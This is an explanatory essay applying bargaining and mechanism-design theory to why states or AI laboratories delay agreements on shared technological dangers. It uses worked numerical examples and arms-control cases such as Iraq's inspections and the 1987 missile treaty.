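# Private information and delay in international agreements on shared technological risk

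## What does it mean to estimate a shared danger privately?

Some dangers threaten several states or companies at once, and none of them can remove the danger alone. Examples include damage to the ozone layer, fallout from nuclear tests and, many people now think, advanced artificial intelligence. The usual remedy is an agreement in which each party restrains itself in return for protection that all of them share. Such agreements often come late, and some are never reached, even when every party would have been better off with one.

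One explanation for delay is private information, which one party knows and the others cannot observe or check. Each party may use its own scientists and tests to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Even without private information, parties may delay because they hope the others will bear the burden, doubt that the others will keep their word, or interpret the same evidence differently. Each cause calls for a different remedy.

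### The parties and their veto

Bargaining models treat each party, whether a state or a laboratory, as a single decision-maker with one set of interests. This is a simplification, since ministries and board members disagree, but it lets researchers study bargaining between parties separately from disagreements within them.

An agreement takes effect only if every party consents. No court can hold a sovereign state to a contract, so Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, let either side veto a settlement at any stage, even after talks have produced its terms. They study crises that may end in war, but any party to a treaty on a shared danger can also refuse. If one does, all of them carry on as before and still face the danger. A party therefore signs only if it expects to do at least as well as it would with no agreement.

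### What a party may be hiding

The terms for describing hidden facts come from auction theory. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2020* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, where the dinner's worth to one bidder does not depend on what the others think of it. A hidden fact like this, which matters only to the party that knows it, is called a private value. In a negotiation over a shared danger, the obvious example is the cost of restraint. A laboratory knows better than anyone which contracts it would lose by pausing a project, and that loss affects its willingness to sign but not how much protection the others would get.

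The size of the danger is a common value, meaning a hidden fact that matters to every party. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, describes several companies bidding for the right to drill for oil in an unexplored area. The amount of oil is the same whoever wins, but each company has hired its own expert to run geological tests and would probably revise its estimate if it saw a rival's results. Parties that have separately tested a dangerous technology are in much the same position.

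A party's capability, or its intention to comply, is harder to classify as purely private or common. Fey and Ramsay write a country's expected payoff from war as its chance of winning minus its cost of fighting. A hidden cost affects only the payoff of the country that bears it, but hidden strength affects both countries' payoffs, because whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's. Economists call the values in such mixed cases interdependent, because one party's information changes what an agreement is worth to the others. A laboratory that is secretly far ahead, or a state that secretly plans to evade the limits, knows something about how much safety the agreement would give the other signatories. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says that most real auctions combine private and common elements, and there is little reason to expect treaties to differ.

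Models represent this hidden knowledge by giving each party a type, which stands for what that party privately knows. The other parties don't know which of several possible types they are facing. For example, a state that has seen frightening test results is a different type from the same state with comforting results.

### A leader and a laggard

In a small example of these definitions, two parties face a danger that is either High or Low, with equal chance. Without an agreement, each party loses 100 if the danger is High and nothing if it is Low. An agreement removes the danger but requires restraint, from which the leader loses 80, because it has the most to give up, and the laggard loses only 30. Both parties know these losses, and both would comply if they signed. Only the evidence about the danger is hidden.

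Each party receives one signal, which in this example means a piece of evidence and not a message to the other side. The signal is either alarming or reassuring, and it is right 75% of the time. The two signals are independent in the sense that, once the true state of the danger is fixed, an error by one party's scientists makes an error by the other's no more likely. (If both teams worked from the same data, a second alarm would add much less.)

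Bayes' rule turns a signal into a posterior, the probability that a party gives to the danger after taking its evidence into account. The rule takes the chance that the danger is High and the party also sees that evidence, and divides it by the chance of seeing the evidence at all. For a party with an alarming signal:

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75

By the same calculation a reassuring signal leaves a posterior of 0.25. Now let the parties pool their evidence. Two alarming signals are far more likely under High (0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625) than under Low (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625). The even prior odds cancel, and the posterior is

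0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.9

Two reassuring signals give 0.1, and one of each cancel out, which returns both parties to 0.5.

An agreement is worth 100 times the posterior to each party, less that party's cost of restraint. With both signals on the table, the possibilities are these:

| Signals | How often | Chance that the danger is High | Leader's net gain | Laggard's net gain | Joint net gain |
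|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarming | 31.25% | 0.9 | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| One of each | 37.5% | 0.5 | −30 | 20 | −10 |
| Both reassuring | 31.25% | 0.1 | −70 | −20 | −90 |

The frequency in the top row is the average of 0.5625 and 0.0625, since High and Low are equally likely. Restraint costs 110 in total and saves 200 if the danger is High, so an agreement benefits the two parties together only when the chance of High exceeds 0.55, which requires both signals to be alarming.

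If each party acts on its own signal alone, without considering what the other's willingness to sign might reveal, an alarmed leader puts the danger at 0.75, values the agreement at 75 − 80 = −5, and refuses. A reassured leader values it even less and also refuses. The parties therefore never sign, and in the 31.25% of cases where both signals are alarming, they lose a joint gain of 70 that they would have found by sharing their signals. Signing regardless of the evidence yields an average joint loss of 10, while signing only when both signals are alarming yields an average joint gain of about 22.

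The lack of a treaty before a disaster does not prove that the bargaining failed. In the example, when the danger is High, both signals are alarming only 56.25% of the time. In the other 43.75% of cases, parties that had shared everything they knew would still have been right to walk away.

In the middle row, at even odds, the laggard still gains 20 from an agreement while the leader loses 30. A laggard with reassuring evidence would therefore like the leader to think the danger is greater than that evidence suggests, so the leader has little reason to trust the laggard's word alone. The calculation also assumes a common prior, meaning that parties with the same evidence would hold the same beliefs. Without a common prior, parties that pool their signals may still reach different estimates.

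### Why hidden information is not enough

The standard account of how such failures can happen between rational parties comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the observation that war destroys things, so some division of the stakes should leave both sides better off than fighting. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls this set of splits the bargaining range.

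The leader and the laggard also have a bargaining range when both signals are alarming. The laggard could pay the leader up to 60 to sign and still come out ahead, or the leader could pay the laggard up to 10. When the signals conflict, the leader would need at least 30 and the laggard would pay at most 20, so no payment would be acceptable to both and they should not make an agreement.

Private estimates can hide a bargaining range that does exist. In Fearon's example, if each state feels certain of victory, each values war at $80, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both. Fearon considers this explanation incomplete, because rational leaders know that their own estimates leave out what the other side knows, and both sides could gain by sharing information and settling on a common estimate. He argues that they don't because each side also wants a good deal, which gives it reason to exaggerate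 its strength or resolve, or sometimes to conceal it. Private information can therefore hide the bargain only when states also have reasons to misrepresent what they know.

Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once, and he had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than the Russians had about his. A frank exchange of information might have led Russia to make concessions, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

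The analogy between war and a shared danger is imperfect, because states at war want opposite things, while parties facing a common threat partly want the same thing. In the example, their interests conflict because restraint costs them different amounts. If it cost each party 55, both would want an agreement in exactly the same cases, and neither would have a reason to slant its evidence.

### Commitment, indivisible stakes and free riding

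A commitment problem can block agreement even when no party hides information. The parties can see a bargain they all prefer, but at least one would have reason to break it later, and the others know this. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than fight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can make a believable promise of peace.

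The same problem arises in the running example if both signals are alarming and public, and each party's restraint removes half the danger, a reduction worth 45 to each party. If both comply, the leader gains 10 as before. If the leader signs but secretly carries on, it gains 45 from the laggard's restraint and gives up nothing. Inspection and penalties might help with this problem, but better evidence about the danger would not.

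Fearon later argued, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), that nearly every attempt at cooperation runs into both difficulties in turn. States must first settle which of many possible agreements to adopt, usually without knowing the least that the other side would accept, and then enforce it against the temptation to cheat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists information asymmetries and problems of commitment and trust as separate risk factors when AI systems interact.

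An agreement could also fail because the parties cannot divide the stakes. Suppose that restraint cost the leader 95 instead of 80. With two alarming signals, the leader would lose 5 by signing and the laggard would still gain 60, so a modest payment to the leader would make the agreement worthwhile for both. If no payment, concession or trade on another issue were possible, the agreement would fail despite a joint gain of 55. Fearon accepts this in principle but doubts that it happens often, since states bargain over complicated matters and can usually link one to another. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. Even when the parties cannot split the prize, there are arrangements that all of them prefer to fighting, but they cannot bind themselves to respect the result. For example, they could hold a lottery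 for the prize, but the loser may refuse to accept the draw.

Free riding is a different problem, because a free rider makes no promise that an inspector could check. It stays outside the agreement and benefits from other parties' restraint. In the modified example, the laggard gains 45 from its own restraint and gives up 30, so it will restrain itself even if the leader does nothing. The leader can then decline to sign and gain 45, which is more than the 10 it would get from taking part. The original example prevents this by requiring every party's consent. If the leader refuses, the laggard does not restrain itself either, so the leader has no restraint to benefit from. Real negotiators may not be able to make that threat credible, because the laggard in the modified example would hurt itself by carrying it out.

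Even so, a motive to free ride does not explain why the parties fail to make a deal that overcomes it. The leader's participation adds 90 to the parties' joint welfare and costs 80, so a payment between 35 and 45 from the laggard would leave both better off than a free ride does. Fearon rejects free riding in alliances as a sufficient explanation of war for a similar reason. Two parties with an enforceable contract should be able to agree on such a payment, but when there are many parties, each may hope that another will pay.

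Powell points out that private information explains long conflicts poorly, because opponents who have fought for years usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well. He also cites the approach to war in 1939, when British leaders became more willing to fight as they grew more certain of Hitler's ambitions, because they found the terms that would satisfy him unacceptable. Negotiations over a shared danger can also fail to reach agreement even as uncertainty fades. If talks stay deadlocked long after the parties have compared their evidence, the cause is more likely to be cost, trust or free riding than information a laboratory still keeps private.

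## Why do parties who fear the same danger not simply tell each other what they know?

In the running example, two alarmed parties miss a joint gain of 70 that they would have found by talking honestly. They are free to talk, but whether either can believe the other depends on how close they are to wanting the same decision.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Such statements are often still useful to the listener.

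### When talk is enough

Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of theory and experiments, retell an example from the philosopher David Lewis. The sexton of Old North Church signals to Paul Revere by hanging no lantern if the British troops are staying at home, one if they are setting out by land and two if they are setting out by sea. Both men want Revere to give the right warning, so the sexton has no reason to mislead him and Revere has no reason to doubt the signal.

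Suppose that the leader and the laggard each lose 55 from restraint, and that they announce their evidence and sign only if both announce alarm. Both then do best by being honest. When both signals are alarming, each party gains 90 − 55 = 35 from signing, so a party that hid its alarm would lose this gain. A reassured party that falsely announced alarm could bring about an agreement only if the other party was alarmed. One signal of each kind puts the danger at 0.5, so the liar would give up 55 for protection worth 50.

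Even so, honest talk is only one possible outcome. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that there is also always a "babbling" equilibrium. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own part.) In a babbling equilibrium, the listener ignores every statement, so the speaker may as well say anything, and the listener is then right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, find this absurd where the parties share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the statement.

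### Which way each party would lie

When the burdens of restraint are unequal, parties usually have a reason to misrepresent what they know. For example, a party that lags behind a rival gains from the rival's restraint, so it has a reason to overstate the danger when its own evidence is reassuring.

A party that wants to carry on has the opposite motive. The leader can veto a treaty it dislikes, but if a regulator could impose the same limits, the leader would want the regulator to think the danger is small.

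Payments can reverse the laggard's motive to exaggerate the danger. The laggard would pay far more for the leader's signature when both signals are alarming than when they conflict, so while it is haggling over the price, it wants to seem less worried than it is. Parties also have a reason to understate their concern when it determines how much they contribute to a fund. The same delegation might therefore exaggerate the danger in talks about limits and play it down in talks about who pays.

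### How much talk survives a conflict of interest

When two parties' interests partly conflict, what they tell each other is less precise but still useful. Suppose the laggard knows how severe a danger is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The leader chooses how far to slow down on the same scale. The leader wants to slow down by an amount equal to the severity, while the laggard wants it to slow down by 0.1 more. Each party's loss grows with the square of the difference between the leader's choice and the choice that party wants.

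The laggard cannot credibly report an exact number. If the leader believed the number, the laggard would overstate it by 0.1. If the leader then subtracted 0.1, the laggard would overstate it by 0.2, and so on. Farrell and Rabin explain that the leader need not stop listening, because talk can have meaning without being precise.

Suppose instead that the laggard says only "mild" or "serious", and the leader understands these to mean below and above 0.3. The leader's best response is to set restraint at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "mild" and 0.65 for "serious". A laggard that knows the severity is 0.2 wants restraint of 0.3. It tells the truth because "mild" gets it 0.15 too little, while "serious" would get it 0.35 too much. At a severity of exactly 0.3 the laggard wants 0.4, and both answers miss by 0.25. It is therefore indifferent between them, which is why the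 boundary has to be there.

The same condition must hold at every boundary when there are more than two categories. If b is the extra restraint that the laggard wants, each category must be 4b wider than the one below it, and N categories fit on the scale only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| Extra restraint the laggard wants from the leader | Most categories that talk can support |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
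| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

With a single category the laggard says the same thing whatever it knows, and the leader learns nothing.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that communication takes this form under far more general assumptions, and that in the most informative equilibrium, the listener does better as the two parties' preferences grow closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still stands.

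The categories also widen in the direction of the speaker's bias. In the two-category example, "serious" covers 70% of the scale and "mild" covers 30%. A report of "mild" from a party known to favour restraint therefore gives the leader more precise information than a report of "serious".

### Why the leader cannot believe the laggard

Signing a treaty is a yes-or-no decision, which leaves less room for vague but honest talk. Suppose the costs are again 80 for the leader and 30 for the laggard, and the laggard reports its evidence before they decide. The leader signs only if it thinks the probability of danger is above 0.8, which requires two alarming signals.

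A laggard with reassuring evidence has a reason to lie about it. Judging by that evidence alone, it puts the danger at 0.25, so an agreement would give it protection worth 25 at a cost of 30. But its report makes a difference only if the leader signs on hearing it, and the leader signs only if its own evidence is alarming. So when a false claim of alarm succeeds, one signal is alarming and the other reassuring, which puts the danger at 0.5 and makes the agreement worth 50 to the laggard, still at a cost of 30. The laggard therefore gains 20 when the lie works and nothing if it tells the truth.

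A laggard with alarming evidence also reports alarm, because it stands to gain 60. The leader therefore hears the same report whether or not the laggard's evidence is alarming, and learns nothing from it. Even when the leader's own signal is alarming, its estimate stays at 0.75 and it refuses, as it would have without the conversation.

Partial trust does not solve this problem, because both kinds of laggard will claim to be alarmed as long as doing so makes the leader even slightly more likely to sign. Sobel gives the general rule that cheap talk cannot influence a listener if every type of speaker prefers the same response. Farrell and Rabin illustrate it with a job applicant who wants the demanding, better-paid job whatever her ability. She would say she is able either way, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

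Unequal burdens do not always have this effect. Suppose the burden of restraint were 55 for the laggard and still 80 for the leader. A reassured laggard would now lose 5 from an agreement with an alarmed leader, so it would have no reason to claim to be alarmed. The leader could therefore believe a laggard that made this claim, and the parties would sign whenever both were alarmed, with the laggard gaining 35 each time. With a burden of only 30, the laggard gains nothing, because the leader knows that the laggard would ask for restraint even on weak evidence.

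The argument assumes that parties lie whenever they benefit from it, but people are often more honest than that. Farrell and Rabin mention a bargaining experiment in which people who could talk achieved more of the available gains than is theoretically possible for people with private information. They infer that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. Moderate honesty would be enough here, because an alarmed leader would sign if it expected a reassured laggard to claim alarm less than about 56% of the time. But a government or a company negotiating over something valuable may not be that honest.

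Damiano, Li and Suen (2010), in *Delay in Strategic Information Aggregation*, find a similar breakdown when two parties must choose between two plans and each has a favourite. Sometimes one plan is better for both, and only the party that favours it knows this. At other times their interests conflict, but neither party can rule out that the other's plan is better for both. If their votes differ, they toss a coin. An uninformed party gains as much by insisting on its favourite when interests conflict as it loses by doing so when the other plan is better for both, so it insists whenever it thinks conflict more likely than not. Both parties then always insist, and the coin decides every case, including those in which they would have agreed had each known what the other knew. Damiano and colleagues prove that, without payments between the parties, no other rule for an immediate decision would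 do better for both, although repeated voting with a penalty for each round sometimes can.

Speakers can convey more information when they discuss more than one subject or address more than one listener. Sobel describes conditions under which a speaker who would exaggerate each of two quantities can still say truthfully which is larger. A laggard that overstates every danger might therefore be believable about which danger is worse. Blume and colleagues report that, in some cases, a speaker who would lie to each of two audiences in private can be honest in public, because a lie that helps the speaker with one audience hurts it with the other. A second listener can also have the opposite effect, as some speakers who would be honest with one listener in private cannot be honest in front of both.

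### Why a party might withhold true evidence

Verifiable evidence, which a party can withhold but cannot fake, would seem to solve the laggard's problem. A laggard with alarming test results would show them, and an alarmed leader would move to 0.9 and sign. If the laggard showed nothing, the leader would conclude that its results were reassuring. Sobel extends this argument to many possible results, where every speaker wants to seem as alarmed as possible. The party with the most alarming result shows it, the party with the next most alarming result then shows its own so that nobody takes it for a calmer one, and so on until any party that stays silent must have the least alarming result. On this reasoning, nobody can keep useful evidence secret for long, so a party that does withhold evidence needs some further reason.

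One reason is that the evidence may reveal more than the danger. A test showing that an AI system can help design a weapon also shows that the laboratory has built such a system. An alarmed laggard expects the leader to be alarmed 62.5% of the time, so showing its results is worth 0.625 × 60 = 37.5 on average. If rivals could use what they learned to do the laggard more than 37.5 in harm, it will keep quiet. A leader that knows this can no longer take silence as reassuring, so it goes back to 0.75 and refuses.

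States face the same problem in military affairs. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, cite research showing that a state may hide its strength even at the risk of war, because an opponent that knew of it would take countermeasures. According to other work they cite, a state that publishes proof of another's cheating may lose the ability to detect cheating in future, for example because the proof reveals how it was obtained.

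### Transparency against security

In Coe and Vaynman's model of inspection, one state could secretly arm, and another could respond by going to war or building up its own forces. A deal in which the first state stays unarmed in return for concessions would save both of them money. For the deal to hold, inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state doesn't try it. But they must not learn so much that the second state would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the deal.

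A hypothetical example shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose a secret effort to arm uses resources worth 5 and has a 20% chance of succeeding before the other side can react, which would bring a benefit of 100. Cheating then gains the state 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15 on average. The deal gives the state a reward of 25, which it loses if the weapons appear or if inspectors catch a failed effort. If inspectors catch a failed effort with probability p, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8p) × 25, which is at least 15 only when p is at least 0.5. If the state can safely allow inspections that catch 60% of failed efforts, a deal is possible. If inspections that catch even 40% would expose it to attack, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

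Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In their account, the other information that inspectors would pick up blocks the deal. Limits on producing fissile material are relatively easy to inspect, because reactors and enrichment plants are large and few. A ban on turning that material into weapons might require visits to many military bases, where inspectors would see much that is unrelated to the ban.

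Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Both Iraq and the United States would have been better off with a deal that verified the suspension than with the war of 2003. But the inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss the threat that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials drew the usual conclusion from silence, that Iraq had weapons to hide, and did not allow for the possibility that it was protecting the regime.

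Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspections, but they reached no agreement on armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared that France would then stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

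Negotiators can soften the trade-off, as they did in the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but later decided that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final arrangements included a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Satellites had helped earlier agreements by letting each side count the other's missile silos. Coe and Vaynman also suggest using a trusted third party, though the CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq even though the inspectors were working for the United Nations.

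These cases show that officials worried about the trade-off, but how often it decided the outcome is less clear. Coe and Vaynman chose cases from different periods and involving different types of weapon, and they calculate that the arms races in them make up almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Only some unknown part of that arming was due to the trade-off. In the missile talks, a government that had come to want a treaty for other reasons might have persuaded itself that inspections were safe. An article in War on the Rocks that looks beyond the American and Russian experience also concludes that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as in better ones.

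The evidence is also about inspecting weapons, whereas the leader and the laggard need to compare estimates of a danger. Sharing an estimate is safer for the laggard in one respect, because it can choose which results to hand over without letting anyone into its laboratories. But the leader then doesn't know which results the laggard left out, and may be unable to find out without asking for the kind of access the laggard wanted to avoid.

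## When does private information rule out an efficient agreement?

So far the leader and the laggard have tried to convince each other with words and test results. They could also pay each other or ask a mediator to design a better procedure. Ideally they would reach an efficient agreement, meaning they would sign if and only if a deal benefits them jointly. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no procedure can guarantee efficiency under fairly ordinary conditions.

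### The price of honesty

The theorem is about a seller with one object and a buyer who may value it more. To apply it to restraint, suppose the parties agree about the danger and the laggard offers to pay the leader to hold back. The leader's cost of holding back and the laggard's benefit are each equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. The two values are independent, and each party knows only its own. A deal is worth making whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, which happens half the time.

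Suppose a deal would cost the leader 40 and benefit the laggard by 60. A mediator asks both parties for their figures and approves the deal if the reported benefit exceeds the reported cost. If the leader's payment rose with the cost it reported, the leader would report more than 40. The mediator can prevent this by paying the leader 60, the highest cost it could have reported without losing the deal. That amount depends only on the laggard's report, so the leader gains nothing by exaggerating. By the same reasoning, the mediator charges the laggard 40, the lowest benefit it could have reported. Both parties now report honestly, but the mediator collects 40 and pays out 60, a shortfall equal to the whole gain from the deal.

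What a party earns because others cannot see what it knows is called an information rent. Here the two rents together are twice the gain that is supposed to pay for them. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other efficient procedure that both parties would join voluntarily needs a smaller subsidy on average. The smallest subsidy is

∫ F(t) × (1 − G(t)) dt

where F(t) is the chance that the leader's cost is below t, G(t) is the chance that the laggard's benefit is below t, and the integral runs from the lowest possible benefit to the highest possible cost. If both figures lie between 0 and 1, this is ∫ t(1 − t) dt = 1/6, or about 17 on the scale from 0 to 100.

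The proof covers every form of negotiation because of a result called the revelation principle. A mediator could ask the parties for their private information and then make the same offers and threats they would have made themselves. A party with a reason to lie to this mediator would also have had a reason to behave differently in the original negotiation. So if no scheme in which the parties report honestly is efficient, no negotiation is either.

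Without a subsidy, the best procedure in this example is for each party to name a price. If the laggard's offer is higher than the leader's demand, they sign at the midpoint of the two prices. The leader demands more than its cost and the laggard offers less than its benefit, so they miss some deals that would help both. For example, a leader with a cost of 40 demands about 52, a laggard with a benefit of 60 offers about 48, and they lose a deal worth 20. They sign only when the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 25, which happens 28% of the time, whereas the benefit exceeds the cost 50% of the time. They still get 84% of the possible gains because the deals they lose are the least valuable ones.

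Even a fixed payment of 50, which each party can only accept or refuse, achieves 75% of the gains. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee 2007) shows that a fixed price can always achieve at least half of the gains, provided that the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect procedure but not fairly good ones.

### What the theorem assumes

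Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that either party can refuse to take part once it knows its own value, and that no outsider contributes money. They also assume that the values are private and independent, and that their ranges overlap. The overlap matters because if the leader's cost were certain to be below 50 and the laggard's benefit certain to be above 50, both would always accept a payment of 50.

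Private information rules out an efficient agreement only if the parties have the right to refuse it. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention an earlier scheme that is efficient and pays for itself, but some parties would expect to lose by joining it. A government can impose such a scheme on its own citizens, but sovereign states can refuse to join.

The theorem also assumes that a sum of money is worth the same to a party however rich it is and whether or not the deal goes ahead. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) relax this assumption and find that efficient trade is possible if the parties' preferences do not depend too strongly on their private information. In a later version, they add that efficient trade is also possible if the parties dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on their choices. These exceptions probably matter most when the stakes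 are large compared with the parties' wealth.

### Why more parties make it worse

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, as many treaties do. Each party privately knows how much it would gain or lose. If these values are independent, then under mild conditions the chance of an efficient "yes" falls towards zero as the number of parties grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that "yes" is efficient.

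Suppose a treaty is worth 60 to each party, and restraint costs each party either 20 or 80 with equal probability. A low-cost party gains 40 from the treaty. A high-cost party loses 20, so it will sign only if the others pay it at least 20.

With two parties, the treaty is worth having unless both have high costs. If only one has high costs, the low-cost party pays it 20. An honest low-cost party gains 40 if the other party's cost is also low and 20 if it is high, or 30 on average. If it pretended to have a high cost, it would gain 60 if the other party's cost is low and nothing if it is high, because there would be no treaty. That average is also 30, so it has no reason to lie.

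With a hundred parties, one false claim almost never prevents the treaty. A low-cost party can therefore claim high costs, collect compensation and still get the protection, so it will be honest only if it receives about as much as it could get by lying. Every party must then be paid about 20, which leaves no one to fund the payments. The parties can make lying risky by cancelling the treaty unless unusually few of them claim high costs, but then they cancel it almost every time.

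| Number of parties | How often the treaty is worth having | Most often any voluntary scheme without a subsidy can achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 69% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 36% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

In ordinary markets, by contrast, trade becomes almost efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow; *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several proofs. A seller who asks too much loses the sale to a competitor, but no other party can replace a state whose signature the treaty requires. Negotiators can drop the unanimity requirement, but then states that stay out can free ride.

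### Hidden costs and hidden strength

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem, the parties do not know whether a mutually beneficial deal exists, whereas states on the brink of war know that some settlement would benefit them both. Fey and Ramsay show that, because of this difference, private information need not rule out an efficient agreement in a crisis, but this holds only for some kinds of private information.

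Suppose two countries are dividing something worth 100, and everyone knows that the first would win a war 60% of the time. Neither knows the other's cost of fighting. A split of 60 to 40 gives each country what it would expect from war without the cost, so both accept it whatever their costs are. But a country with a low cost of fighting then gets no more than it would with a high one. Fey and Ramsay prove that, if costs may be as low as zero, this is true of every procedure that always avoids war. If countries with certain costs could expect better terms, others would pretend to have those costs. A country can therefore benefit from having a low cost of fighting only in negotiations that sometimes end in war.

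Hidden strength is a harder problem. Suppose two countries dispute a prize worth 100. Each is equally likely to be weak or strong, a strong country beats a weak one 80% of the time, and equally strong countries each have a 50% chance of winning. A strong country that does not know its opponent's strength expects to win 65% of the time. If war costs each side 10, war is worth 55 to the strong country, so it will not accept a procedure that gives it less on average. A weak country can do whatever a strong one would do, so in a procedure that never leads to war it must also expect at least 55. Two countries cannot both get 55 out of 100, so every procedure carries some risk of war.

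In this example, the problem disappears if the two countries' costs of war add up to at least 30, or if an outsider contributes 10. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that no procedure guarantees peace when the total cost of war is below a threshold, and that an outside subsidy can make up the difference. They illustrate hidden strength with the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Egypt and Syria did not know how well Israel's army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts, though few people doubted that Israel would defend itself.

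When parties face a shared danger, hidden costs of restraint are harmless only if everyone knows that the agreement is worth signing for each party, whatever its cost. If protection were worth 60 to each party and restraint never cost more than 50, they could all sign without making payments or revealing their costs. If some parties might lose by signing, the difficulties that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe return. A laboratory that may be secretly far ahead is more like the strong country, because it will hold out for generous terms and its rivals can pretend to be far ahead too.

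### What changes when the estimates are correlated

In all the examples above, a party learns nothing from its private information about what the others know. But estimates of a single danger are correlated, because tests of the same technology tend to give similar results. In the running example, where restraint lowers the leader's payoff by 80 and the laggard's by 30, an alarmed party puts the chance that the other is also alarmed at 62.5%, while a reassured party puts it at 37.5%.

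*Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Crémer and McLean, 1988) shows how a seller can exploit such differences. If bidders know something about each other, the seller can often earn as much as if she knew what each was willing to pay, by attaching a suitable lottery to each bid.

A mediator could use the same idea to make the laggard honest. If the laggard reports alarm, the mediator pays it 15 when the leader also reports alarm and charges it 25 when the leader does not. The bet is worth, on average:

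Alarmed laggard: 0.625 × 15 − 0.375 × 25 = 0

Reassured laggard that lies: 0.375 × 15 − 0.625 × 25 = −10

Without the bet, a reassured laggard could gain by falsely reporting alarm. If the leader believed the report, the laggard would gain 20 whenever the leader was alarmed, or 7.5 on average. With the bet, the laggard would lose more by lying than it gained. An alarmed leader can therefore believe a report of alarm, and both parties gain from signing. An honest laggard breaks even on the bet on average, so the mediator does too.

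The running example also has a simpler remedy, which does not rely on the correlation or need a mediator's money. Suppose the agreement includes a payment of 25 from the laggard to the leader, and each party can only accept or refuse. If only alarmed parties accept, a party's decision matters only when the other is alarmed, so it should assume this when it decides:

| Party | Gain without the payment | Gain with the payment |
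|---|---|---|
| Alarmed leader | 10 | 35 |
| Reassured leader | −30 | −5 |
| Alarmed laggard | 60 | 35 |
| Reassured laggard | 20 | −5 |

Both parties sign exactly when both are alarmed, which is the efficient outcome. Any payment between 20 and 30 has the same effect. Below 20, a reassured laggard would sign as well, and above 30, a reassured leader would.

### Why the remedies are fragile

The payment works because evidence in the example comes in only two kinds, with a gap between them. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a similar exception to their theorem. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 is efficient. It no longer is if values in between have even a small probability. Real test results come in many degrees, and no single payment would separate all the cases correctly.

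The parties also have to settle on the payment without haggling. If an alarmed leader could demand 50, a reassured leader would demand it too, since it would gain 20 if an alarmed laggard agreed. The laggard could then no longer infer from the demand that the leader was alarmed.

A privately known cost makes an efficient agreement harder still. Suppose the leader's cost is either 80 or 130 and only the leader knows which. When both parties are alarmed, the agreement still produces a joint gain of 20 at the higher cost, but a high-cost leader needs a payment of at least 40. A low-cost leader would accept that payment even after seeing reassuring evidence. A payment below 30 prevents this but rules out any agreement with a high-cost leader.

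Bets about the laggard's evidence cannot reveal the leader's cost of restraint, because two leaders with the same evidence expect the same return from any such bet even if their costs differ. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, show that Crémer and McLean's result generally fails when parties' beliefs about each other do not determine their own preferences.

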